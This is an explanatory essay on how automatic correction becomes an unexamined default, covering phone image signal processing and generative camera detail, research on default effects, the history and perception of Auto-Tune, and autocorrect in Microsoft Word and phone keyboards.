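# How automatic correction by AI becomes a default that few people examine

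## Processing layers, defaults and why people stop noticing them

In automatic correction, software alters a recording, picture, text or answer without a specific request. Examples include spelling correction, pitch correction in recorded singing, noise reduction in phone cameras and the rewriting of sentences by language models. This software can be called a processing layer because it sits between the making of a thing and the person who receives it. The original is the version before the layer altered it. Most processing layers run by default, meaning they are on unless someone turns them off. Much of what they do is useful, and some of it is indispensable.

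### A photograph from sensor to screen

A phone could not produce a decent colour photograph without a processing layer. According to *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a phone's sensor measures about 5 by 4 millimetres, compared with 36 by 24 in many larger cameras, and its small aperture lets in roughly a hundredth of the light. But the phone has about a hundred times the computing power of the larger camera, and manufacturers use it to make up for the missing light.

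When someone takes a photo, each photodiode (the light detector behind a single pixel) turns light into electrical charge. Photodiodes cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers cover the sensor with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, and each pixel measures only one of the three colours. These readings, called the raw image, go to the image signal processor (ISP), a dedicated chip that turns them into a finished picture within milliseconds. The ISP subtracts the small false reading that the sensor gives even in darkness. It fills in dead pixels, which the factory has already mapped, with values calculated from their neighbours. It also evens out the brightness, because less light reaches the edges of the sensor than the middle. The chip then estimates each pixel's two missing colours from nearby pixels that did measure them, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values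 in an ordinary digital photograph are therefore estimates, even without AI.

White balance comes next, to compensate for the tint of the lighting, followed by denoising, tone adjustment and sharpening. Most phones also merge several quick exposures into one picture. This account is simplified, since *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) points out that a modern ISP can contain hundreds of proprietary stages. Two phone makers can also buy the same chip and tune it to produce different-looking photographs.

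People don't want to look at raw images, so the kind of change software makes to a photograph matters more than the fact that software processed it.

Noise removal is the mildest kind of correction. Noise is random variation in the readings, some of it from the electronics and some from the nature of light, and denoising tries to recover the value that a steadier measurement would have given. Substitution goes further, because the software discards a value and replaces it with a likelier one, as with a dead pixel or a misspelt word. This usually works because likely values are usually right. It fails when the unlikely value was the true one, so the errors tend to affect rare surnames and odd readings, which are often what people most wanted to record.

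A generative AI model produces new content resembling its training data, so it can add plausible detail that was not in the input. Researchers call this invented detail hallucinated. Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, trace the problem in cameras to how engineers train the models. A model penalised for every departure from the true picture tends to blur an ambiguous smudge, while a model rewarded for pictures that look real produces crisp detail, whether or not the scene contained it. In one of their examples, a phone's zoom sharpened a licence plate too distant for the lens to resolve and turned the letters R and M into A and N. In another, a brightened night photograph looked better than the darker version but contained a QR code that no longer scanned. Masud and colleagues, most of whom worked at Samsung, consider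 most invented detail in today's cameras benign, such as crisper edges and textures. They worry about the rest because people tend to trust a picture that comes straight from a camera.

These kinds of change overlap. Someone reading that licence plate would call it a substitution, one letter for another. A workable test is how tightly the input constrains the result. A demosaiced green value has green measurements right beside it, whereas the input held almost no information about the letters on the plate.

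### Why people keep the default

Users can turn off some processing layers. Behavioural scientists have studied whether people opt out of defaults like these, but mostly outside software, and their best-known evidence concerns organ donation.

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not organ donors unless they said so, a second read that residents were donors unless they objected, and a third had to choose without a default. When donation was the default, 82% agreed to it, compared with 42% when not donating was the default and 79% when there was no default. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort can hardly explain the gap. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the seven where the law presumed consent, an average of 98% of people counted as willing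 donors, against about 15% in the four where people had to sign up. A Dutch campaign had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of 15.8 million, and the rate did not change.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The results varied very widely, with 46 showing a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showing none and two showing an effect in the opposite direction. Effects were larger in consumer decisions, the category closest to phones and software.

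Jachimowicz and colleagues consider three explanations for why people stick with defaults. Keeping the default takes less effort, people read it as a recommendation from whoever set it, and they treat it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss. When trained raters scored each study for these influences, the implied recommendation and the sense of possession were associated with larger default effects, but effort was not. They caution against dismissing effort on that evidence, since few of the experiments made switching hard. Governments sometimes do make it hard, as when Chile replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement at one point.

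People also leave defaults in place because they don't know about them. These experiments could hardly capture this, because every participant saw a question, and phone owners often don't. The setting may be several menus deep or may not exist. The closest everyday parallel is an example Columbia Business School uses to explain Johnson's work, in which someone clicks "next" all the way through a software installation and accepts a default with each click.

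Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the 2003 organ donation experiment with 1,920 people and found a smaller effect. Under the donor default, 73.5% agreed to donate, compared with 62.5% under the non-donor default. That gap was 11 points, compared with 40 in the original. Their repeat of a related experiment, on signing up for health surveys, found no overall default effect.

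*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) challenged nudges more broadly. Nudges are small changes to the way a choice is presented, and defaults are one type. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the paper put the average effect of all nudges near zero, but called the evidence inconclusive for the group that includes defaults. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average over such different interventions reveals little about any one of them, and that the same statistical models imply a wide spread of real effects around it. That seems right, and it leaves defaults among the better-supported nudges, but it does not support the figure of 40 points.

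Making consent to organ donation the default does not necessarily lead to more donations. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched to presumed consent, and found no rise in the number of people whose organs doctors recovered. *Crowding out effects of opt-out defaults*, which covers countries that switched between 2000 and 2023, found a small rise that was not statistically significant. An earlier review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), had already counted presumed consent as one factor among many. Families can still refuse, and hospitals need surgeons and coordinators. This problem hardly affects software, where a setting acts directly, so a sharpening filter that is on sharpens every picture.

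*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports experiments in which defaults had the most influence on people who decided quickly, and little or none when decisions took longer. Few people deliberate over a camera setting, so it is reasonable to expect defaults in software to hold at least as well as they do in questionnaires. However, none of these studies measured a processing layer that its users did not know about.

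### Infrastructure, and techniques that lose their name

People can keep a default and still be aware of it. The most useful account of how that awareness fades comes from a study of worm biologists. Over three years in the early 1990s, Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder visited 25 laboratories that worked on a tiny nematode, while computer scientists built a shared software system for the field. Most of the biologists said they liked the system, but most never signed on. In trying to understand why, Star and Ruhleder concluded in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996) that infrastructure is a relation between a thing and the people around it. The water supply is part of making dinner for a cook, the job itself for a plumber, and one variable in a calculation for a city planner. They thought it was more useful to ask *when* something is infrastructure, and for whom.

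"Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure" (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) lists eight properties of infrastructure. It is embedded in other structures, and it supports a task without having to be assembled each time. It extends beyond a single event or place. Newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join a group, and it shapes the group's habits and is shaped by them. It follows standards, and it is built on what was there before. People usually quote the last property, that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out.

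An image signal processor fits the list of infrastructure's properties well, except when it fails. The phone's owner uses it without thinking about it, as a cook uses running water, while the engineer who tunes it works on it directly, as a plumber works on the pipes. People usually notice infrastructure when it breaks, as when a washed-out bridge stops traffic. But a processing layer can fail without appearing to break. A licence plate with two wrong letters still looks like a licence plate, and a sharper one than before processing, so nobody notices the error until somebody compares the result with the original or with reality. Failure is therefore least likely to make people notice a layer when its output is most plausible.

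Infrastructure can remain visible to the people who use it. In Havana, thousands of volunteers have maintained StreetNet, a computer network separate from the internet, and *Internet-human infrastructures* (2020) describes its cables running from house to house in full view of the street. The people who depend on that network also string its wires, whereas a phone's ISP is maintained by other people, out of the user's sight.

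People also stop using the name "AI" for things that work. Books on AI usually credit the saying "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" to John McCarthy, who coined the term artificial intelligence. O'Toole (2024), in *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, could trace that attribution no further back than October 2011, after McCarthy had died. The idea is much older, and by 1971 Donald Michie was crediting Bertram Raphael with the view that AI is a collective name for problems nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. Tesler, in *Adages and Coinages*, gives his own version, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", and notes that people commonly misquote it as a remark about *artificial* intelligence. He was criticizing the habit of redefining intelligence to keep it human. Programmers meant something narrower, their habit of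 reclassifying their own successes. O'Toole's example is software for algebra and calculus, an early goal of AI research that became an ordinary branch of algorithm design once it succeeded.

O'Toole suspects that the habit may be out of date. Even so, people have tended to call technologies "AI" more because they are new than because of how they work, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies. A layer that changes a great deal may have stopped being called AI years ago, or may never have been called that. Asking whether a product "uses AI" is therefore a poor way to find out what it changes. Five other questions work better, and they apply to a retuned voice as well as to a chatbot's answer.

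1. Who switched the layer on? It may have been the person who made the recording, the manufacturer of the device, or a platform that handled the file afterwards.
2. Can the person affected see it? That person is often someone other than the user: a listener, a reader, the driver whose plate is in the photograph.
3. Can that person turn it off? For some stages, such as demosaicing, the question barely makes sense. For others the switch exists but belongs to somebody else.
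4. Does anyone keep the original? In a phone the picture as it stood before the generative step exists briefly inside the ISP and then usually disappears. Masud and colleagues propose storing 180 kilobytes of extra data with each photograph, from which software could reconstruct a close approximation.
5. Who found out what the layer did, and how? Sometimes the maker documented it. Sometimes a user noticed something odd, or an outsider ran a known-input test, which means feeding the layer something whose true content the tester already knows and comparing what comes out. The date matters too, since the time between switching a layer on and discovering its effects is the time during which people relied on it unexamined.

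## Pitch correction in recorded singing

Record producers paid engineers to correct singers' wrong notes years before software did the job automatically. Marty Williams, an engineer in Nashville, made a career of it. Daley (2015), in *Off The Record*, recounts how Williams set up in 1993 with a drum controller, a digital sampler and sequencing software. He copied a phrase from the master tape into the sampler, changed its pitch and recorded it back in time with the music. He charged $75 an hour. At the height of the business he and a few staff worked 18 hours a day, and he says he worked on hundreds of records that never credited him.

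The labels preferred to keep the tuning quiet. Country music is marketed partly on authenticity, and Glenn Meadows, former owner of the studio where Williams opened the business, told Daley that producers and labels "didn't want to admit" that some of their artists couldn't sing very well. Williams thought tuning a voice was no different from any other studio processing, but he understood why his clients wanted discretion. Two decades later, he still wouldn't name the major artists.

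*A Brief History of Pitch Correction in Music* (Pangburn, 2018), published by the audio software company iZotope, traces pitch correction to the 1940s, when engineers changed the speed of a tape machine to raise or lower a passage. Eventide's Harmonizer, from 1975, could shift a voice slightly before it began to sound wrong, and by the 1980s engineers could paste a retuned sample over a bad note. All these methods were slow, because somebody had to find each wrong note by ear and decide how far to move it. People like Williams could therefore tune only as many records as their working hours allowed.

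### How Auto-Tune moves a note

Auto-Tune, which Antares released in 1997, removed that limit. Its inventor, Andy Hildebrand, was an electrical engineer who had interpreted seismic data for Exxon and had played the flute professionally as a teenager. His patent, *Pitch detection and intonation correction apparatus and method*, explains how the software finds the pitch of a voice, chooses a target pitch and moves the voice towards it.

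A sung note is a sound wave that repeats, and the time one repetition takes is its period. The shorter the period, the higher the note. The software receives the voice as 44,100 measurements, or samples, a second, and it measures the period in samples. To find the period, it tries many lengths. For each length L, it compares the latest L samples with the L samples before them, using two running totals. E(L) is the sum of the squares of the last 2L samples. For H(L), the autocorrelation, the software multiplies each of the latest L samples by the sample L places earlier and adds up the products. E(L) − 2H(L) equals the sum of the squared differences between the two stretches of sound. When L matches the period, this sum is close to zero for a real voice, and it would be exactly zero if the voice repeated perfectly.

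Earlier devices looked for landmarks in the wave, such as the points where it crosses zero, and went wrong when a complicated sound crossed zero several times in one cycle. Autocorrelation uses every sample, so it is much less prone to such errors. Valhalla DSP's *Auto-Tune, autocorrelation, and seismic analysis* points out that Hildebrand did not discover it. Engineers had used it to detect pitch since at least the 1970s, and Eventide's pitch shifters used it in the 1980s. The difficulty was the amount of arithmetic. Hildebrand noticed that when a new sample arrives, almost everything in the two totals stays the same, so the software only needs to add the newest term to each and subtract the oldest. That takes four multiplications for each length, and Hildebrand told Priceonomics that they replaced a million.

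Next, the software needs a target note, usually the nearest one in a scale the user has selected, though the target can also come from a keyboard.

A singer aiming for the A at 440 hertz (cycles per second) might sing 452. Musicians measure such errors in cents, or hundredths of a semitone, and this one is 1,200 × log₂(452/440), about 47 cents. At 44,100 samples per second, one cycle of the singer's voice lasts 44,100/452, or about 97.6 samples, whereas a cycle of a true A lasts about 100.2. The ratio is 0.973, so the software reads the recording at 0.973 of its normal speed, estimating values between samples where it has to, and each cycle stretches to the right length. Reading slowly makes it fall behind the singer, so it skips 12 whole cycles a second, the difference between 452 and 440. Neighbouring cycles are so alike that the joins are hard to hear.

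If a singer aiming for A is slightly sharper, at 453 hertz, the pitch is just over 50 cents above A and the nearest note is A sharp. If the user has selected a scale containing all twelve notes, the software moves the pitch up to the wrong note. Choosing the song's own key usually prevents this, but the software can still "correct" a pitch that the singer intended. Wager, Tzanetakis and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Autotuner* that professional singers often centre their notes slightly away from the standard scale, and that soloists tend to sing a little higher than their accompaniment. In Daley (2003), *Vocal Fixes*, the engineer Joe Barresi says that if the guitar is slightly sharp and the singer has followed it, a perfectly tuned vocal sounds worse.

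The last setting determines how quickly the voice moves to its target. In the patent it is a number between zero and one, where zero makes the pitch jump and a value near one makes it drift. On the product it became a dial for "retune speed". A singer's voice takes a moment to settle on a note, often slides into it, and wavers around it several times a second. A slow correction barely responds to movements that quick, so over a long note it lowers the singer at 452 hertz to 440 and leaves the slide and the waver in place. But a short note may end before the correction is complete.

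At its fastest setting, the software immediately cancels every departure from the target pitch. Slides turn into steps, vibrato flattens, and the voice changes notes faster than a throat can. Duinker adds in *Auto-Tune as instrument* (2025) that the software shifts the resonances of the singer's mouth along with the pitch. In natural singing, those resonances stay the same as long as the vowel does. Listeners may not notice the mismatch after a small correction, but they can hear it when the software shifts the voice by a semitone or more.

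### "Believe" and the habit of tuning

Hildebrand included Auto-Tune's fastest setting, zero, "just for kicks" and didn't expect anyone to use it. Cher's producers, Mark Taylor and Brian Rawling, used it on "Believe", which came out in October 1998, became a worldwide hit and made Auto-Tune audible to the public. In *Recording Cher's 'Believe'* (Sillitoe, 1999), Taylor credited the strange vocal to a Digitech Talker, a pedal that blends a voice with a synthesizer. He explained how he had shifted the synthesizer's notes slightly behind Cher's and kept the effect to single syllables. The magazine later added a footnote saying that the sound was really Auto-Tune with its speed set too fast, and that the producers had wanted to protect a trade secret.

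Auto-Tune was already spreading quickly before "Believe", which came out less than two years after the software's release, although Priceonomics writes that it remained a secret of the recording industry for its first three years. Before Auto-Tune, studios recorded dozens of takes and spent days splicing the best moments together. Hildebrand said that with it they could concentrate on getting an emotional performance, send the singer home and repair the pitch afterwards. Studios that worked faster could charge less, which put pressure on the others. "Once two or three studios had it, they all had to have it," he told Red Bull Music Academy Daily's *Instrumental Instruments*. A friend of his had once earned $60,000 for retuning Cher's songs by hand, phrase by phrase, and Hildebrand says Auto-Tune put him out of business overnight.

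Auto-Tune's format also helped it spread. It was a plug-in, a small program that runs inside a larger one, in this case Pro Tools, the recording software that professional studios were already adopting. Studios could use it without sending tapes elsewhere. Amateurs could use it too once home computers were able to record music. Version 8, from 2014, cost $399, simpler versions cost less, and pirated copies were free. The singer T-Pain, who built a career on the audible effect, started with a free copy from the internet. Antares also sold hardware for concerts. Its marketing director, Michael Logue, told Daley that by 2003 arena acts were touring with the hardware and the Grand Ole Opry, the country music show, had it on its broadcast feed. Competitors followed, including Melodyne in 2001. According to Musicology Now's *Melodyne's Nature*, its developers had designed it for composing, and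 users turned it into a pitch corrector.

The default use of Auto-Tune is a professional habit rather than a factory setting, though it can be as hard to escape. *A Brief History of Auto-Tune* (Marshall, 2014) describes an engineer who lightly tuned the singer of a band with a deliberately rough, garage-like reputation. The band complained that the result sounded far too good. The engineer could not in good conscience restore the original performance, and instead tuned it again, pulling some notes *out* of tune to hide the other corrections. Seth Firkins, who worked with the rapper Future, said he had never asked whether Future wanted Auto-Tune: "I just always do."

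People often say that 99% of recorded music used pitch correction by 2010. Marshall attributes the figure to Daniel Griffiths, the editor of the magazine *Future Music*, and calls it a ballpark estimate, adding that exact numbers are hard to find. Studios had little reason to document the practice, but it would still have been the norm if the true figure were 80%.

### The argument over authenticity

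At the 2009 Grammy Awards, the band Death Cab for Cutie wore blue ribbons to protest against what their singer, Ben Gibbard, called Auto-Tune abuse. Their bassist, Nick Harmer, predicted that future musicians would never practise, because the computer would do the work. The same year, the rapper Jay-Z released "D.O.A. (Death of Auto-Tune)", which won a Grammy.

Hildebrand's best-known reply is to ask whether the actor who plays Batman is cheating because he can't really fly. One weakness of the comparison is that everyone in the cinema knows about the wires, while someone who bought a country record in 1995 had no particular reason to suspect that the singer had missed the notes. Hildebrand's other argument seems better. He points out that splicing hundreds of takes together was itself an artificial way of correcting pitch, and that listeners had long accepted it, or at least hadn't objected.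 A story in Nashville Scene supports him. At an industry panel, someone asked Owen Bradley, who produced Patsy Cline, what it was like to work with a singer who had such perfect intonation. He replied that she sometimes sang flat or sharp, and that they had worked very hard to get those classic performances. She often fought him about singing a line again.

Bradley's method did require Cline to sing the line eventually, and some country singers regard that as the essential difference between his method and tuning. Vince Gill and Trisha Yearwood told their producer not to tune their voices, according to Nashville Scene, while Martina McBride preferred to work on a song 50 times or more before recording it. Garth Brooks kept takes in which his pitch wavered, because he cared more about the feeling in them. In 2002 Allison Moorer put a sticker on an album promising that it contained no vocal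 tuning, which suggests that buyers might otherwise have expected it.

The patent claims that when a voice is out of tune, "the emotional qualities of the performance are lost", which these singers would dispute. Nashville Scene's account of one session suggests how tuning can indirectly make a recording less emotional. A producer tuned a singer's first rough vocals, planning to bring him back to sing them with more feeling. The singer liked the tuned version and decided he was done. The producer blamed the record's disappointing sales on the singer's laziness, not the software, but the rough vocals would not have sounded finished without tuning.

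Pitch correction can also help a performance. Donal Hodgson, an engineer who has worked with Sting, once ran Auto-Tune on the sound a singer heard while recording. The singer stopped worrying about small errors and sang better. Barresi shows inexperienced singers their mistakes on Auto-Tune's graph, which is often enough for them to fix the notes themselves.

Other artists stopped treating the sound as a flaw to hide. T-Pain, who can sing well without Auto-Tune, used it because he wanted a voice unlike anyone else's. Kanye West used the effect throughout *808s & Heartbreak* in 2008, and Bon Iver and Future later made it part of their styles. Duinker argues that in trap, a form of hip-hop, Auto-Tune functions as an instrument, because performers react to what it does to their voices and compose with it. *In Defense of Auto-Tune* (2011), on the blog Sounding Out!, goes further and welcomes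 its power to free singing from the "tyranny of talent". These defences concern an effect that everyone can hear, so they don't answer complaints about hidden correction.

Concealed pitch correction caused a controversy in 2010 on the British talent show *The X Factor*. Viewers suspected that an 18-year-old contestant's audition sounded too good, and The Week's *Simon Cowell's 'Auto-Tune' scandal* reports that the programme then admitted to fixing some performances after filming, but insisted that the judges had heard the raw versions. The audience at home was also supposed to be judging the singers, and it had heard the corrected versions. Dan Gable, a dubbing mixer, told the trade magazine Broadcast that plenty of people in music used the technology on live shows, but he and two other audio specialists thought it went against the spirit of a talent contest. Most of the disagreement about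 tuning seems to depend on what listeners want from a performance. Correction helps a pop single deliver the pleasant sound they are buying, but in a contest it hides how accurately the singer performed, which is what they want to know.

### Whether the obvious effect hid the subtle one

After "Believe" and T-Pain, "Auto-Tune" came to mean a robotic warble. Listeners who knew it by that sound could easily assume that a voice without the warble was untouched. Some of the evidence fits this. Antares says its product is most often used for subtle correction, yet the obvious effect made T-Pain the main target of ridicule. The country singer John Rich said in an interview quoted in WGNA's *Big & Rich Not Concerned About Perfection* that Auto-Tune was on nearly everything, and that he didn't know whether listeners knew what it was. According to Red Bull Music Academy Daily, most vocalists who use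 Auto-Tune will never admit it.

Nashville labels had kept tuning quiet for years without an audible effect to distract people. "Believe" made people in the industry more open about it, and Logue said the song made it acceptable to admit using Auto-Tune. Moorer's sticker, the arguments in Nashville Scene and the *X Factor* row all came later, and all concerned correction that was meant to pass unnoticed. The famous effect probably taught the public that tuning existed but gave them a poor way of recognising it, though this is an inference from a few episodes. A better test would be to ask listeners which records they believe are tuned and compare their answers with the studios' files.

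### What listeners can hear

Cardinal Peak's *Did the Manhattan Transfer Use Auto-Tune?* quotes Hildebrand as saying that nobody can detect gentle correction, including skilled producers and algorithms. Josh Binder, a studio engineer, told Daley in 2003 that correction wasn't hard to detect, at least for people who had heard the vocal before and after. Both could be right, because the public almost never hears the uncorrected vocal.

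Experiments on pitch suggest that listeners would have accepted many of the errors that studios fix. *The Linked Dual Representation model of vocal perception and production* describes a study in which musically experienced listeners accepted errors of up to 50–70 cents in a recording of a highly trained singer. For synthesized tones, people accept only 10–15 cents. By the standard for the recorded voice, the singer at 452 hertz might have needed no correction, but an engineer looking at a graph of the note would still see that it was 47 cents sharp. *The mistuning perception test* reports that listeners without musical training judge a singer's accuracy reliably, but that the ability to hear mistuning varies from person to person, so averages don't describe every listener.

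Wager and colleagues, some of whom worked at the karaoke company Smule, ran a blind comparison using recordings of eight volunteers, from beginners to semi-professionals. They corrected the recordings with a neural network that used the accompaniment and, separately, with a simple program that moved each note to the nearest semitone. Ten musically trained listeners then heard pairs of clips and chose the more accurate one. They chose the network's version over the original 33 times and the original 35 times. They chose the simple program's version 24 times and the original 34 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Listeners also reported no difference in naturalness. They may have preferred correction when the singing was moderately off key, but the evidence for this is a few dozen choices. Both programs shifted each note as a whole and kept the pitch variation within it, as gentle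 studio correction does. The result supports the claim that such correction is hard to hear, but gives little reason to think that it improved the singing much.

Heavy correction changes how people hear a voice. In *Salience of Frequency Micro-modulations in Popular Music* (2023), Bürgel and Siedenburg played people two-second clips of mixed music along with a single voice or instrument, and asked whether that sound was in the mix. People find an instrument more easily when they hear it alone first, because they know what to listen for. A natural lead vocal doesn't need this cue because it attracts attention by itself. When the researchers flattened every small fluctuation in the vocals, the vocals lost this advantage and, like instruments, became easier to find when heard first. Restoring the fluctuations brought back much of the advantage. The small fluctuations that a perfectionist might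 want to remove therefore seem to be part of what makes a voice stand out. The experiment used total flattening, so its result may not apply to the lighter correction on most records.

Neither experiment asked people whether a voice had been tuned, or whether they would mind. Software might eventually detect tuning. In *Spectrogram-Based Detection of Auto-Tuned Vocals in Music Recordings*, Gohari, Bestagini and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to tell original clips from tuned ones. They knew of no earlier attempt, although Auto-Tune had been on sale for 27 years. Commentators take its use for granted. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and the creative economy, states that Auto-Tune is on every pop vocal people hear, but gives no count. Studios could provide one. Hodgson, for example, puts "AT" at the start of the name of every track he has tuned by hand, so that he can later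 trace each part of the finished vocal.

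## Autocorrect in word processors and phones

Studio engineers choose which vocals to tune, but Microsoft made spelling correction automatic for Word users in 1993, when it added AutoCorrect to Word 6.0. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Microsoft's Office programs at the time, explains how the feature came about in *036. Fancy Wizard and Red Squiggles*, a chapter of his memoir *Hardcore Software*.

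### AutoCorrect in Word 6.0

Word already had a feature called the glossary, which replaced a short phrase with a longer one when the user pressed F3. Hardly anyone used it, which Sinofsky attributes to the awkward key. Dean Hachamovitch, a program manager, realised that the space bar could do the same job, since people writing English press it after nearly every word. He then realised that Microsoft could fill the glossary in advance with common typing errors. Anyone who typed "teh" and a space now got "the", and the list held hundreds of similar entries. The feature took little work to build, and Microsoft used "teh" in its print advertisements.

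Office still works this way. Microsoft's help page describes two lists, one of words people type and one of the words that replace them. Users can read, add and delete entries, so the effects are easy to predict. Office also has a less predictable option, which substitutes the best match from the spelling dictionary.

Capitalization errors were harder to correct. Word 6.0 could repair "dEAR sIR" and switch off the caps lock key that had caused it, but it did not correct "THis", a common error caused by holding the shift key too long. Always making the second letter lower case would have damaged business abbreviations such as "PCs", so the team held the correction back until it had a better solution for Office 95. Users can now list their own exceptions.

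The Excel team resisted automatic correction of typos in formulas because a wrong fix could insert the wrong formula or point to the wrong cell. Sinofsky calls this a real concern, but he also found the team stubborn, and his group responded by asking whether Excel users never made typos. The team's caution looks wise now that Excel is known for a different automatic conversion, which changed gene names in scientific data. A formula that points to the wrong cell can still produce a believable number, so the error is usually harder to notice than a wrong word in a letter.

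Sinofsky's main lesson was that users who saw a few wrong corrections felt the feature was always wrong. He concluded that leaving an error for the writer to fix was much better than introducing one. This is a manager's recollection, based partly on angry letters, but it explains why the early list was so conservative.

Microsoft was still extending the default three decades later. Microsoft (2025) told customers that Teams, its workplace chat program, would correct common misspellings by default from December 2025. Users could turn this off, and administrators did not need to do anything. People can add their own autocorrect entries in Outlook but not in Teams, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Teams Messaging Gets Autocorrect* (2025). The University of Portsmouth tells its staff that there is no central way to manage autocorrect across Microsoft's programs.

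### The red squiggle

AutoCorrect could fix only a small share of errors, so Word still needed a spelling checker. The existing checker interrupted writers by going through the document one suspect word at a time. To see how people used it, Microsoft gave volunteers a version of Word that recorded their commands but not what they wrote. When people accepted a suggested spelling, it was almost always one of the first few on the list. Word already used the pauses between keystrokes to renumber pages, and the team realised it could check spelling in those pauses too. In Office 95, a wavy red line appeared under each suspect word, and right-clicking the word showed the most likely alternatives.

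When AutoCorrect in Microsoft Office replaces a word, the writer has to notice the change. A small button appears if the pointer passes over the corrected word. The spelling checker's squiggly underline leaves the word as it is until the writer acts. Microsoft could flag far more words than it could safely replace, because a mistaken underline annoys the writer, while a mistaken replacement changes what the reader receives.

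Members of the Phenis family wrote to Bill Gates to complain that Word underlined their name, and they liked the suggested alternative even less. Microsoft removed the suggestion. Writers can also accept wrong suggestions. Early word processors changed "cooperation" to "Cupertino", a city in California, and *How Does Autocorrect Ducking Work, Anyway?* reports that the error reached documents published by the United Nations and NATO. If the change was a spelling suggestion, as the article describes it, somebody probably accepted it each time.

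### How a phone chooses a word

A fixed list of corrections is not enough for a touchscreen. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (2017), by Ouyang, Rybach and other Google engineers, puts the error rate on phones at 8–9% of letters. If those errors were independent, more than a third of five-letter words would contain at least one. The paper explains how a keyboard can recover the intended word.

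The software combines two estimates. A spatial model estimates how likely a tap is to land where it did if the person was aiming for a particular key, usually using a bell curve centred on that key. A language model estimates how likely each word is, given the words before it. The keyboard multiplies the two estimates for each candidate word, allowing for missing and extra letters, and compares the best candidate with the "literal", the letters the person tapped. If the candidate scores higher by a large enough margin, it replaces the literal when the person presses space or types punctuation.

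Suppose someone types "Thanks Efa". Efa is a Welsh girl's name, and F is next to V on the keyboard. The probabilities in this table are made up.

| Candidate | Chance of these taps if the person meant this word | Chance of this word after "Thanks" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Efa, if the phone's vocabulary lacks it | 0.6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000006 |
| Efa, if the vocabulary includes it | 0.6 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

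If the keyboard's vocabulary lacks Efa, Eva scores about 167 times higher. A keyboard that corrects a word when an alternative scores, say, at least 50 times higher would change the name. This helps someone who meant Eva and mistyped it, but someone with a friend called Efa makes the same taps and gets the wrong name. Once the vocabulary includes Efa, that name scores three times higher than Eva, so the keyboard leaves it unchanged.

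Google's engineers consider two kinds of mistake when deciding how readily the keyboard should correct text. A cautious keyboard leaves many typos alone, while an aggressive one changes words that were right, such as "you're far" to "you're fat", "sometimes without the user noticing", as Ouyang and colleagues put it. To reduce such errors, the software scores unfamiliar words letter by letter instead of ruling them out, and it adds a penalty for changing a valid word. A strong language model can override even an accurate tap, according to *Can Capacitive Touch Images Enhance Mobile Keyboard Decoding?* (2024), which proposes limiting the possible keys when a finger lands close to the centre of one. Google's keyboard also has a model that can reassign a tap near the edge of a key to the neighbouring key, as Sivek and Riley mention in *Spatial model personalization in Gboard* (2022).

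The keyboard can also change a word after the writer has moved on. "Food" is a reasonable first word in a message, but if the next word is "luck", the writer probably meant "good". In a test on more than 3,000 quickly tapped words, Ouyang and colleagues found that these later corrections cut the share of wrong words from 5.78% to 5.07%. They warned that changing earlier words might surprise people, and suggested doing it only for recent words and with high confidence.

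### Neural language models on phones

That system used an n-gram model, which estimates the next word from counts of short word sequences. A neural network can take more of the sentence into account. In June 2023 Apple announced that the iPhone keyboard would use a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. Fortune (2023) reported that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, promised the keyboard would learn to stop changing a common expletive to "ducking". According to Willison's *A look at Apple's new Transformer-powered predictive text model*, the programmer Jack Cook took the predictive-text model apart and found that it had about 34 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has.

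Google's network was smaller still, at 6.4 million parameters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder*, compared it with the n-gram model in live tests on millions of users. They measured how often people changed a word while typing it or afterwards, which was 4.5–7% of words under the old system. The neural model reduced this rate by a relative 0.26% in US English and 1.19% in British English, so a British rate of 5% would fall to about 4.94%. Google had already given US English more attention, which left less to improve. The company considers any relative gain above 0.1% significant, and with so many users even a small gain affects many words. But the measure counts only words that people change, so it misses wrong corrections that nobody notices.

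The network's vocabulary covered 30,000 of the 170,000 words on the keyboard's full list. The keyboard scored the other 140,000 without using the surrounding sentence. Zhang and colleagues explain that Google had not replaced the whole system with a neural network because mistakes would be much harder to fix. In the older design, engineers can fix a mistake by adjusting a weight.

Some iPhone users think autocorrect has become worse. *Fix iPhone Autocoreet Pleaese* (2026) quotes the technology journalist Joanna Stern, who noticed more mishaps on her iPhone 17 Pro and saw friends hurriedly correcting mangled messages. She said Apple's iOS 26.4 update had fixed only part of the problem. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Fixes iPhone Keyboard Accuracy Bug* (2026), that part was a separate keyboard fault. When people typed quickly, the keyboard showed a tap but sometimes dropped the letter, so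 autocorrect had to guess from an incomplete word. MacRumors also withdrew its account of a viral video that seemed to show letters changing by themselves, because the person in it was swiping across the keys with autocorrect turned off.

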